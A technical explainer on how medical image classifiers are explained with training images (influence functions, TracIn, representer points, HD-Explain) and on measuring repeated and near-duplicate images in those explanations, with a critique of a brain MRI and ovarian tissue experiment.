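# Repeated and Near-Duplicate Training Images in the Explanations of Medical Image Classifiers

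## How a classifier's decision is explained with training images

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a slice of a brain scan or a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns one label from a fixed list of diagnoses. Most are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers set by training on labelled images. The classifier gives a probability with the label but no reason for it. In *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification*, Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2022) blamed the slow uptake in clinics mainly on that missing reason. One way to supply a reason is an example-based explanation, which shows a few images from the training set next to the label.

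Suppose a radiologist opens an MRI slice from a patient with a suspected glioma, a tumour of the brain's supporting cells. The classifier labels it "high-grade glioma" with a probability of 0.94. Below the label, the software shows three slices from the training set, all labelled "high-grade". The radiologist compares them with the patient's slice and decides whether the similarities are medically relevant.

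*Improving a neural network model by explanation-guided training for glioma classification* (Šefčík and Benesova, 2021) describes a similar tool for a network that classified gliomas as low-grade or high-grade. The brain scans came from a public collection covering 76 patients with low-grade gliomas and 260 with high-grade ones. For each new slice, the tool retrieved similar reference slices and drew lines between the regions that made the pair similar. Many of the lines ended outside the tumour. The network was right 72% of the time, but only about a quarter of what drove its output lay inside the tumour. The lines made this problem easier to see, because a viewer who saw only the retrieved slices could easily have assumed that the tumours made them similar.

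Explaining how the software picks its three images requires a few terms. The training set consists of $n$ pairs $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, each an image and its label. The network's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ is a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla L(z, \theta)$ lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on some images and then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

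The embedding $f(x)$ is the network's internal vector for an image, usually the values in the last layer before the output. It may have a few hundred or a few thousand entries, and the final layer turns it into class scores. The new image is the test case, $z'$. An explanation method scores each training image against the test case and ranks the training images by score. The $k$ highest-scoring images form the top-k list, such as the top-3 list the radiologist above saw.

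Calculating a loss requires a label, but in the clinic nobody yet knows the correct label for the test case. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the formulas work with any label. If the predicted label is used, the scores apply to the answer the classifier gave, whether or not it was correct.

### Nearest neighbours in the embedding space

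The simplest score is closeness. The software computes the embedding of the test case and of every training image, then measures the distance

$$d(z, z') = \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert_2$$

and lists the $k$ training images with the smallest values. Some versions use the angle between the vectors instead. The same calculation on raw pixels would also return similar images, but as Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, note, it would be informative about the data and hardly at all about the network. The embedding brings the network in, because training has shaped it.

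Researchers can choose which layer to search. Šefčík and Benesova searched every hidden layer, and different layers can return different neighbours. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists this dependence on the quality of the embedding as a limitation of example-based methods for tissue images. Poché and colleagues describe other practical problems. Where training images are sparse, the nearest one may still be far from the test case. The network may also assign a neighbour to a different class from the test case, which is confusing when the neighbour is meant to support the prediction. Distance also doesn't show what two images have in common, so a viewer may focus on their colour when the network's vectors are close because of their shape.

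### Leave-one-out and influence functions

Closeness leaves out what a training image did during training. The direct way to find out is to delete the image, train again and compare:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, z') = L(z', \theta_{-z}) - L(z', \theta)$$

Here $\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters after training without the image $z$. A positive leave-one-out influence means that removing the image raises the test loss, so the image was helping. Computing this influence for every image in the training set takes $n + 1$ trainings, which is infeasible for a set of 100,000 chest X-rays.

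Measuring an image's influence by deleting it and retraining is also noisy, because the network's starting values and the order of the images are random, so two trainings on identical data give different networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a small network trained on a standard dataset on concrete, where the spread of outputs was almost the same whichever example was deleted. Predicted and measured effects agreed only after averaging over a very large number of retrainings. The effect of deleting one image from a large medical dataset is probably at least as hard to detect.

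Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took them from robust statistics. The derivation goes like this:

1. Give training image $z$ a tiny extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average training loss.
2. The parameters that minimise this loss shift, at the rate $-H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it records how sharply that loss curves in each direction.
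3. Multiply the shift by the gradient of the test loss to get the change in test loss.
4. Deleting the image is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$.

The result is test gradient times inverse Hessian times training gradient:

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z', \theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Dividing by $n$ gives the estimated leave-one-out effect. (Koh and Liang's own formula has a minus sign in front, because they measure what happens when an image gains weight. With the sign used here, positive means helpful.)

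The training gradient is large for images that the network fits badly, so outliers can receive high scores. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the network's parameters can change with little increase in the loss on the other training images. Koh and Liang tested its effect on a simple model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful for classifying a test 7, but including it showed that many were harmful.

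In 2017, their predictions closely matched real retraining on a simple model for all ten digits. The theory suits such models because it assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) observe that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and that the standard fixes to the Hessian move the score away from the leave-one-out effect it is supposed to estimate. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) also describes influence functions as comparatively inaccurate for models with very many parameters, though by far the most widely used method of their kind.

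The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian. With $p$ parameters it has $p \times p$ entries, so current software approximates it, often one layer at a time. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied one such approximation, EK-FAC, to two models that take both images and text, with chest X-ray classification among the tasks. The paper sorted training examples by the absolute value of the score, so readers need to know that the list can include images that pushed against the prediction.

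Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring training examples are relevant to a model's output by training pairs of language models with and without the examples that carried a chosen property. On average the influential examples were relevant, though they did not always contain the property itself. No comparable guarantee exists for medical images, and the result should not be applied to them without a test.

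### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, dropped the question about deletion and looked at the training run that actually took place. If step $t$ uses training image $z$ with step size $\eta_t$, the parameters change by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$. For small steps the test loss then falls by approximately

$$\eta_t \, \nabla L(z', \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

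When the two gradients point the same way, a step that improves the fit to the training image also improves the fit to the test case. The image's TracIn score is the sum of these amounts over every step that used $z$. Images with positive scores are called proponents, and images with negative scores are called opponents. In a small digit-classification network, the approximate and actual changes in loss per step had a correlation of 0.978.

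Nobody stores the parameters at every step, so the practical version uses a handful of saved copies of the network, called checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z', \theta_i)$$

This method doesn't require a Hessian or a model trained to a minimum of the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it loses some accuracy. The choice of checkpoints also affects the ranking. When Garima and colleagues used the scores to look for wrong labels in a set of everyday photographs, they found more mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with a later one. Using only the last checkpoint can be a bad choice because the gradients have become small by then.

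In that search, TracIn found more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points (described next) found less than half. However, the test scored each training image against itself, so it is decent evidence that the method finds odd images but only indirect evidence about the lists a clinician would see.

### Representer points

The method of Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, splits a class score into one contribution per training image. The final layer multiplies the embedding by a weight matrix $W$, so the class scores are $s(x) = W f(x)$. Add a penalty $\lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$ to the training loss and train until the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero. Setting that gradient to zero and solving for $W$ gives a sum over the training images, and therefore

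$$s(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, f(x_i)^{\top} f(x'), \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2 \lambda n} \frac{\partial L(z_i, \theta)}{\partial s(x_i)}$$

Each term multiplies a training image's weight by the similarity between its features and those of the test case. The image's weight is the same for every test case and has one entry per class. With the loss that most classifiers use, each entry is proportional to the gap between the image's true label for that class (1 or 0) and the predicted probability. An image that the network already classifies correctly with near certainty therefore gets almost no weight.

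An invented example shows how this affects the list of training images. The test case has the embedding $(2, 1)$. Training image A, a high-grade tumour that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.99, is at $(2, 1.1)$. Training image B, also high-grade but with a probability of only 0.60, is at $(1, 2)$. A is 0.1 from the test case, and B is about 1.4 away. Leaving out the common factor $1/2\lambda n$, A contributes $0.01 \times 5.1 = 0.051$ to the high-grade score, and B contributes $0.40 \times 4 = 1.6$, about thirty times as much. Representer points would therefore rank B first, even though A is the nearest neighbour.

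Few networks finish training with the exact penalty and zero gradient that the method requires, so Yeh and colleagues refit the final layer to reproduce the original outputs. This took less than a minute in their test on VGG-16, a pretrained image network. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the method covers only the final layer, while influence functions can cover the whole model. If a training image taught an earlier layer to detect a ragged tumour edge, the method does not measure that contribution.

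### Similarity and influence

These scores answer two questions that are easy to run together. Which images look alike inside the network? Nearest neighbours answer that. Which images shaped this decision? Influence functions and TracIn try to answer that one, and so does relative influence, a variant that discounts images with a large effect on the whole model. Representer points mix the two, since a training image needs both a large weight and a similar embedding to score high. (HD-Explain, a kernel method, also scores pairs of training image and test case.)

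The most influential training images are easy to confuse with the most similar ones, because the two lists often look the same. In the experiments of *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), the most helpful training images for a photograph of a samosa were other samosas with the same triangular shape and golden crust. The harmful ones included gyoza and apple pie, which look similar but have different labels. More generally, according to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a training image opposes a prediction when the model treats it as similar to the test case but its label differs. Similarity therefore plays a part in influence, but it doesn't determine how strong the influence is or, as Koh and Liang's harmful 7s show, whether it helps or harms the prediction.

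The two kinds of score also differ in how they can be tested. An influence score is a prediction of what retraining would do. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes the usual test, which is to retrain the model on random subsets of the training data and check whether the summed scores rank the subsets in the same order as the measured outcomes. A distance between embeddings is correct by construction, so it can't be tested this way, but closeness in that layer may have little to do with the diagnosis. The radiologist sees three pictures under a label in either case, so the software has to show which kind of score was used to choose them.

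Two related techniques produce similar displays. Content-based image retrieval searches a hospital archive for past cases that resemble the patient's image, and it does not require a classifier. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) describes prototype networks, which compare a new image with a small set of learned typical cases and compute a prediction from those similarities, so the examples are part of the decision.

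### What clinicians are promised

*Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), a review of image retrieval in radiology, describes the cases shown to clinicians as "precedents with known outcomes", meaning past patients whose images resemble the current one and whose diagnosis has since been confirmed. Doctors already look for such precedents when they consult an atlas or ask a colleague who has seen something similar. The intended uses include support with rare or ambiguous findings, teaching, faster reading and closer agreement between readers. They also include explaining a classifier, on the grounds that a radiologist can judge an automated answer more easily next to familiar cases.

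Some studies in a review by Spada and colleagues found that retrieving similar images helped readers. One gave nine readers the three most similar chest CT scans for each of 100 cases of suspected lung scarring, and both accuracy and agreement improved. In another, on diffuse lung disease, retrieval cut reading time by 31.3%. But these studies tested retrieval as an aid to the reader, not whether similar images help anyone notice that a classifier is wrong, which is the purpose of an explanation. As of May 2026, the review found no commercial retrieval system for clinical radiology.

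According to the review, a retrieved case also needs documented follow-up and a diagnosis confirmed by tissue, laboratory or genetic tests. Without these, even a very close match can mislead. Similarity also depends on the task. Lesion shape matters most for diagnosis, change in volume for treatment response, and location in an emergency, but a single embedding combines them into one distance. A classifier's training set may also lack confirmed diagnoses and follow-up, since training requires only an image and a label. Unless someone has linked the images to patient records, the software can show the radiologist that an earlier slice was high-grade, but not how that patient fared.

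## What a repeated explanation is, and how often it was found in brain MRI and ovarian tissue

Repetition across cases means that the same training image appears in the top-k lists of different test cases. Suppose the radiologist from the glioma example opens a second patient's scan, which shows a tumour in a different part of the brain. The classifier again returns "high-grade glioma", and the software shows the same three training slices as it did for the first patient.

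The software could instead have shown three different files from one earlier patient, showing slices a few millimetres apart, or three saved versions of one slice, one cropped and another compressed. Versions that differ only by small changes like these are near-duplicates. Redundancy within a list means that the list contains several near-duplicates or several images of one patient.

Either can occur without the other. If the explanations for ten patients all show the same three slices, each from a different training patient, no list is redundant, but only three images fill the 30 places. If each explanation instead shows three different slices from a single training patient, and that training patient is different for each of the ten, no image repeats, but each list shows only one earlier patient when it appears to show three.

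Someone who knows which files belong together can find redundancy in a single list. Measuring repetition across cases requires comparing lists, so it takes a set of test cases and a record of what the software showed for each.

### Counting repeated images

The simplest measure is coverage, which Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2025), in *Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, introduced to compare explanation methods. Write $T_i$ for the top-k list of test case $i$, and take $n$ test cases:

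$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{\left| \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} T_i \right|}{n \times k}$$

Coverage is the number of different training images shown, divided by the total number of places on all the lists. If 100 test cases with $k = 3$ bring up 60 different images, coverage is 60/300, or 20%. Its reciprocal, here five, is the average number of lists in which each shown image appears.

A coverage figure is hard to interpret without the number of test cases, $n$, because coverage depends on $n$ even when the explanation method stays the same. For example, software might show every patient with the same diagnosis the same three images. With four diagnoses, that makes 12 images in all. If eight test cases include all four diagnoses, coverage is 12/24, or 50%. With 40 test cases it is 10%, and with 400 it is 1%.

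Useless lists can also easily reach high coverage. Software that drew three images at random from a collection of 7,023 for each of 100 test cases would reach a coverage of about 98%, but its lists would not explain anything.

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, defined three further measures. Example popularity is the probability that a given training image $x$ appears on the list of a randomly chosen test case. With $n$ test cases to hand, the estimate is

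$$\mathrm{Pop}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[x \in T_i]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the image is on the list and 0 if it isn't. Popularity separates situations that have the same coverage. In the example with 60 images and 300 places, every image might appear on exactly five lists, or one image might appear on all 100 lists while the other 59 share the remaining 200 places. In the second situation one image has a popularity of 1, and an auditor would certainly want to look at it.

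The active domain is the number of training images that could ever appear on a list, for any test case at all. Dividing by the size of the training set, $N$, turns it into a share:

$$\mathrm{Dom} = \frac{\left| \{ x : \mathrm{Pop}(x) > 0 \} \right|}{N}$$

A finite set of test cases gives only a lower bound on how many different training images can appear in the lists, since the next case might add one that hasn't appeared before.

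Explanation overlap is the average Jaccard similarity between the lists of two test cases, which is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$\mathrm{Over} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i \cup T_j|}$$

Two top-3 lists with two images in common contain four different images in total, so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. With one image in common, the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2.

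Nematov and colleagues calculated these measures for a network that sorted photographs into dogs and fish. The average overlap for influence functions was 0.14 with two images per list and 0.16 with ten. The value for ten is about what two lists have when they share two or three images. For relative influence, overlap was only 0.02 with two images and 0.06 with ten. (The most popular images were usually ambiguous ones that the network fitted badly.)

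The paper's active-domain values are probably coverage, calculated by dividing the number of different images by the number of places on the lists instead of by the size of the training set. For influence functions, the value fell from 0.095 with two images per list to 0.040 with ten. Active domain can't fall as lists get longer, because a top-10 list contains all the images in the top-2 list. Multiplying each value by the length of the list gives numbers that rise, from 0.19 to 0.40. If the values are coverage, influence functions had a coverage of 9.5% with two images per list and 4% with ten, against 37% and 15% for relative influence.

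None of these measures is about redundancy within a list. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, give an example from text messages. A classifier correctly labelled a message as spam, and the four training messages with the highest influence were almost the same message four times. All a user could learn was that similar texts had the label "spam". A common way to put a number on this is the average distance between the images on one list:

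$$\mathrm{Div}(T) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

If $d$ is the distance between embeddings, a list of exact copies has a diversity of zero. Diversity has no natural unit, so it should be compared with a reference, such as the average distance between random training images of the same class. It also depends on the choice of $d$. A rotated copy can be far from its original in raw pixels but very close in the embedding. Two slices of one patient, one through the tumour and one just past its edge, may be far apart in both raw pixels and the embedding.

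Counting source groups avoids this problem, but it requires a record of where the images came from. A source group is all the training images that come from one original image, one lesion or one patient. The number of different source groups on a list, divided by the list's length $k$, is 1 when every image comes from a different group and $1/k$ when they all come from the same group.

### Files and patients

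Coverage can also be counted by file or by source group, and the two results can differ widely. Suppose the software shows 30 different files for ten test cases with $k = 3$, and all the files come from six training patients. Coverage is then 30/30 (100%) by file but 6/30 (20%) by patient.

The 20% figure doesn't establish what the radiologists saw, because different arrangements of images could produce it. Each list could hold three images of a single patient, with four of the six patients filling two lists each and the other two filling one each. Or each list could hold images of three different patients, with each patient contributing one image to each of five lists and any two patients appearing together on exactly two lists.

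| | One patient per list | Three patients per list |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by file | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage by patient | 20% | 20% |
| Different patients on each list | 1 | 3 |
| Lists on which the most frequent patient appears | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average overlap, counting patients | 0.09 | 0.30 |

With one patient per list, every list is redundant but images repeat only a little across cases, whereas with three patients per list, no list is redundant but each training patient appears in the lists of half the test cases. Telling these situations apart requires counting patients both within each list and across lists.

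A published coverage figure based on files is an upper limit on coverage by patient, because the images shown can't come from more patients than there are images.

### The experiment on brain scans and ovarian tissue

Sarvmaili and colleagues measured repetition while testing their own explanation method, HD-Explain. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with about 11 million parameters, on four image collections. The two medical collections were a public set of 7,023 brain MRI images in four classes and a private set of 20,000 microscope images of ovarian cancer tissue in five classes. The other two were standard benchmarks from outside medicine, CIFAR-10 (60,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

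The paper's data summary lists "Yes" under "Duplicated Samples" for both medical collections and "No" for CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't define a duplicate or give a number, so only an audit of the files could settle how many there were. The researchers also used augmentation, which means adding versions of the training images altered by random cropping, rotation, shifting, horizontal flipping and added noise.

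HD-Explain was compared with influence functions, TracIn and representer points. Influence functions and TracIn were restricted to the last layer of the network, the only layer that representer points cover, because computing gradients for every parameter took too much memory and time. TracIn was also computed from only the final checkpoint, which Garima and colleagues had warned can be a poor choice. The results may therefore not carry over to influence functions or TracIn computed on a whole network. A last-layer score depends only on the embedding and the errors in the class probabilities, so it contains less information for distinguishing two images that the network classifies in the same way.

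#### How HD-Explain scores an image

Like influence functions and TracIn, HD-Explain works with gradients, but with respect to the pixels and not the parameters. For an image $x$ with label $y$, write $p(x)$ for the list of class probabilities that the network returns and $p_y(x)$ for the probability of label $y$. HD-Explain first computes

$$s(x, y) = \left[ \nabla_x \log p_y(x), \; \log p(x) \right]$$

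The first part lists, for each pixel, how fast the log-probability of the label changes as that pixel gets brighter. The second part lists the log-probabilities of all the classes.

Let $a$ be the test case with its predicted label and $b$ a training image with its true label. The default measure of plain similarity is $k(a,b) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert a - b \rVert^2)$, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. (This $k$ is a function and has nothing to do with the length of the list.) The score is

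$$\kappa(a,b) = \mathrm{tr}\left(\nabla_a \nabla_b k\right) + k \, s_a^{\top} s_b + (\nabla_a k)^{\top} s_b + (\nabla_b k)^{\top} s_a$$

The first term mostly reflects how similar the two images are. The second multiplies that similarity by the agreement between the network's responses to the two images. The last two compare the difference between the images with the pixel changes that would make the network more certain. Sarvmaili and colleagues conjecture that these last two terms reflect how the prediction would change if a training image were closer to the test case.

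The formula comes from statistics, where the average of $\kappa$ over all pairs in a dataset is the kernelized Stein discrepancy, a measure of how badly the dataset fits a probability model. HD-Explain uses the value of $\kappa$ for a single pair as an explanation score. This requires a probability for the images themselves, which a classifier doesn't supply, so HD-Explain treats every image in the dataset as equally likely. The HD-Explain paper acknowledges that this looks hasty and defends it only for comparing real images with each other.

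The practical gain is reduced storage. A brain image of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour channels needs 49,152 numbers for the pixel gradient and four for the classes. A full gradient over the parameters of ResNet-18 would need about 11 million numbers.

With the default similarity, every term contains the factor $k(a,b)$, so the score shrinks towards zero as two images get further apart. The listed images therefore tend to resemble the test case in detail. A variant, HD-Explain\*, makes the same calculation on the embedding and the last layer, which makes it the fairer comparison with the baselines.

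#### What the lists looked like

For each medical collection, the paper shows the lists for two test images that the network put in the same class. A red triangle marks any training image that appears on both lists. All three baselines tended to return similar lists for the two test images, and Sarvmaili and colleagues concluded that these methods explain a class more than an individual case. The training images that HD-Explain listed matched each test image more closely, including in the direction from which the scanner imaged the brain. In a similar display for house numbers, representer points returned the same list for two different test images.

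These two pairs, one of brain scans and one of tissue images, show that repetition across cases happens in medical images, but not how often. To measure its frequency, the paper uses coverage and a second measure called hit rate.

Hit rate is how often the method returned the original training image when the test case was a slightly altered copy of it. The alteration was either a very small amount of random noise or a horizontal flip. Each training image had 30 altered versions, for more than 300,000 runs per collection.

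| | Baselines | HD-Explain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10% to 50% | substantially higher |
| Hit rate with added noise | at most 10% | over 80% |

The 10% to 50% range covers all four collections, so it is not specific to medical images. It means that each training image the baselines showed appeared on two to ten lists on average. HD-Explain\* also had a hit rate above 80%. It uses the same last layer as the baselines, so that layer evidently contains enough information to find the original image, and the restriction to it can't be the whole reason the baselines missed it.

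Coverage stayed roughly the same with flipped images. HD-Explain's hit rate fell because flipping moves almost every pixel, but it fell less for the variant that uses the embedding.

### Problems with the coverage figure

The paper does not report $n$ or $k$ for the coverage count. As the example of software with fixed lists showed, a completely rigid method can score 50% or 10% depending only on the number of test cases, so the reported range of 10% to 50% is hard to compare with results from other experiments. The comparison between HD-Explain and the baselines within this experiment is still valid if all the methods had the same test cases and lists of the same length, which seems likely.

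The altered copies raise a further question. Suppose the count had included all 30 versions of all $N$ training images at once. There would be $30N$ test cases, and the software could return at most $N$ different images, so coverage could not exceed

$$\frac{N}{30N \times k} = \frac{1}{30k}$$

Coverage can be at most 3.3% with one image per list and 1.1% with three. The published figures are far higher, so coverage must have been counted differently, perhaps with smaller batches or one version per image.

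Coverage also depends on which images are in each batch. If a batch contained several versions of the same brain slice, a good method would return the same list for all of them, and coverage would fall even though the method was working correctly. This problem was probably small, because HD-Explain found the original more than 80% of the time and still had high coverage, which is possible only if most test cases in a batch came from different images.

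The paper describes more than 10,000 training images in each collection, but the brain MRI set has 7,023 images in total. The count may have included augmented versions. If so, the explanation methods may have searched those versions too, and a slice and its rotated copy would count as two different images whenever they appeared on two lists. Coverage by file would then overstate the variety a radiologist sees. The duplicates already in the medical collections have the same effect.

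The finding is stronger for the baselines when patients are counted instead of files, because their coverage of at most 50% could not rise and would quite possibly be much lower. The finding is less secure for HD-Explain, whose high coverage might shrink considerably under a patient count, which nobody has published. The paper also does not measure redundancy within a list, although a method that favours close resemblance seems likely to put near-duplicates next to each other.

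These measurements also call for caution because the test cases were altered training images, not scans of new patients. The network had already learned from nearly the same pixels, so it was probably more certain about them than it would be about a new patient's scan. Apart from the few lists shown, the amount of repetition in the baselines' explanations for new patients has not been measured.

### What the hit rate measures

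When given a training image with a trace of noise added, the baselines found the original only 10% of the time. This is weak evidence against them unless the original is the best explanation for the noisy copy. That assumption fits similarity much better than influence.

Influence functions and TracIn, like representer points, give almost no weight to a training image that the network already classifies correctly with near certainty, so the original can get a low score even when it is almost identical to the test case. The low score is reasonable if the training set has two hundred similar slices, because deleting one would hardly change the prediction for its noisy copy, and leave-one-out would also rank it low. But if the slice is unusual and the network has memorised it, deleting it could change the prediction a great deal, and the low score would be a failure of the method. The experiment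 doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The noise test also suits HD-Explain particularly well, because the method's score includes pixel similarity as a factor, and a little noise leaves that similarity almost unchanged. A nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels would probably do very well on this test without using the network, but the baselines didn't include one.

Near-duplicates can also lower the hit rate. If the brain collection contains two copies of a slice and the method returns the wrong one, the test counts a miss, although the radiologist would see the same picture. If every image had ten interchangeable versions and the method ranked one of them first at random, it would find the right file 10% of the time. The entry "No" for CIFAR-10 makes this hard to believe as an explanation for all the collections, unless the pool included the versions from augmentation. Any copies were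 also in the pool HD-Explain searched, yet it still found the right file in more than 80% of runs. Uncounted near-duplicates may therefore have lowered the baselines' hit rates, but they are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

### Duplicates, class labels and other causes

Despite the entry "Duplicated Samples: Yes" and the red triangles, the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that copies in the medical data caused the repeated explanations. Baseline coverage was also no more than 50% on CIFAR-10, where the paper lists no duplicates. And extra copies give a method more files to choose from, so on their own they tend to raise coverage by file.

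Sarvmaili and colleagues blame the class label instead, saying that images with the same predicted class receive similar lists however else they differ. The preprint of *Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu, 2024) linked the low coverage directly to the repeated images in the medical examples, but the published paper no longer makes that link. The class label is a plausible cause and is consistent with the pattern appearing in all four collections, but they didn't test it separately. A test could compare the overlap between cases of the same predicted class with the overlap between cases of different classes. Isolating the effect of duplicates would require removing the copies, retraining the network and measuring coverage again.

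Coverage also depends at least partly on how the explanation method measures similarity. Replacing HD-Explain's default similarity function with another common one, the inverse multiquadric, raised both coverage and hit rate on the same training images and task. With a plain dot product, HD-Explain did worse than with the other two functions but still better than the baselines. Low coverage is therefore not by itself evidence that the classifier treats its cases alike.

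HD-Explain's lists may vary for reasons that have little to do with the diagnosis. On CIFAR-10, Sarvmaili and colleagues found that its top images had the same colours, background and object position as the test image. In an MRI scan, the equivalents would be brightness, the outline of the head and the angle of the slice. Two patients with the same tumour could get completely different lists because their heads were at different angles in the scanner. Coverage would then be excellent, but a radiologist might learn very little about the tumour.

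No clinician judged any of the lists. Sarvmaili and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of medical similarity to practitioners. Their results show that HD-Explain repeats explanations less often and more often retrieves the original of an altered image, but they do not show that its examples are better for diagnosis.

### When repetition is correct

Coverage is highest when every test case gets different images, but sometimes two cases should get the same ones. If a radiologist submitted two neighbouring slices of the same tumour, a method that returned unrelated images for them would look unreliable. The AIDE paper by Nematov and colleagues lists continuity, the principle that similar inputs should receive similar explanations, among the accepted criteria for explanations. A batch of test cases with many slices per patient will therefore have low coverage under any method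 that meets this criterion.

A small class can also force repetition. Suppose the training set has only 12 images of a rare tumour and 20 new cases receive that diagnosis. With three images per list there are 60 places to fill, so coverage can't exceed 20% unless some lists include images of something else.

For influence scores, another possibility is that the repetition accurately describes the classifier. If deleting one training image would change the predictions for fifty patients, a list of influential images should include it for all fifty, even if their radiologists find it unhelpful. Retraining without the image could confirm the effect, if it is large enough to distinguish from the randomness of training.

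A better measurement would compare overlap with the similarity of the test cases, for example by sorting pairs of cases from most to least alike and calculating the average overlap at each level. If overlap is high for neighbouring slices and drops quickly for unrelated patients, the repetition is probably justified. If it stays high for every pair with the same predicted class, the lists contain almost no information specific to the individual patient.

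Deciding which cases are alike is hard. Distance in the embedding is convenient, but it comes from the same network that the lists are supposed to explain, so two tumours that the network fails to distinguish would count as similar and their shared list would look justified. A radiologist or pathologist would have to choose pairs that differ in a way that matters for diagnosis. Sarvmaili and colleagues chose their pairs by predicted class, so some of the repeats they marked with red triangles may have been appropriate.

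## Training images that turn up for many different cases

Some training images turned up for many different test images even on CIFAR-10, which has no recorded duplicates, so copies can't be the only cause. The other causes depend on the explanation method. Influence scores favour training images that the network fits badly. Scores computed from the last layer tend to favour images that represent a whole class, and a nearest-neighbour search favours images close to the middle of the embedding space.

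### Training images with long gradients

A globally influential image is a training image with a large effect on the whole model, and so on many test cases. It usually has a high loss, perhaps because it has the wrong label or shows a tumour that looks like another type. The gradient of the last layer shows why this matters. With the usual loss, it is the product of two vectors:

$$g = e \, f(x)^{\top}, \qquad e = p(x) - y$$

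Here $p(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities, and $y$ is the label as a vector, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The length of the gradient is the length of the error $e$ times the length of the embedding.

In a task with two classes, a typical training image and an outlier might have equally long embeddings. If the network gives the typical image's correct label a probability of 0.99, its error on that image is $(-0.01, 0.01)$. If it gives the outlier's correct label a probability of 0.05, its error is $(-0.95, 0.95)$, and the outlier's gradient is 95 times as long as the typical image's.

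Leave the Hessian aside for a moment. The score is then the product of the training gradient $g$ and the test gradient $g'$:

$$g' \cdot g = \lVert g' \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\varphi$$

The typical image scores highest when its gradient points in the same direction as the test gradient, giving a cosine of 1. Even then, the outlier scores higher if its own cosine is above 1/95, which corresponds to an angle below about 89.4 degrees. The outlier therefore ranks above the typical image for nearly every test case it helps.

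The inverse Hessian can make this worse. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) explains this for a network that recognised phases of a quantum system. Common training examples have gradients in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the data constrain the parameters tightly in those directions. An outlier's gradient may point in a direction where the loss is almost flat. The inverse Hessian divides each part of the gradient by the curvature in its direction, so a curvature of 0.01 multiplies that part by 100, while a curvature of 10 divides it by 10.

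*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) illustrates the effect with two classes of points in a plane, separated by a straight line. One outlier was the most influential training point for every test point in a large region, and in the rest of the plane the most influential point was always one of five other high-loss points. The same happened with handwritten digits, where one badly fitted training digit was the most influential for several different test digits.

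### Relative influence as a limit on global effect

Barshan and colleagues proposed asking a different question. If every training image may change the model by only a fixed small amount, which one changes this prediction most? The answer follows from the influence formula:

1. Change the weight of training image $z$ by $\epsilon$. The parameters shift by approximately $-\epsilon H^{-1} g$, and the test loss changes by $-\epsilon \, I(z, z')$.
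2. Require the shift in the parameters to be no longer than $\delta$. The weight can then change by at most $\delta / \lVert H^{-1} g \rVert$.
3. Use the largest change allowed. The test loss changes by $\delta \, |I(z, z')| / \lVert H^{-1} g \rVert$ in size.
4. Drop $\delta$, which is the same for every training image.

Keeping the sign, so that positive still means helpful, gives the relative influence:

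$$I_{\mathrm{rel}}(z, z') = \frac{I(z, z')}{\lVert H^{-1} g \rVert}$$

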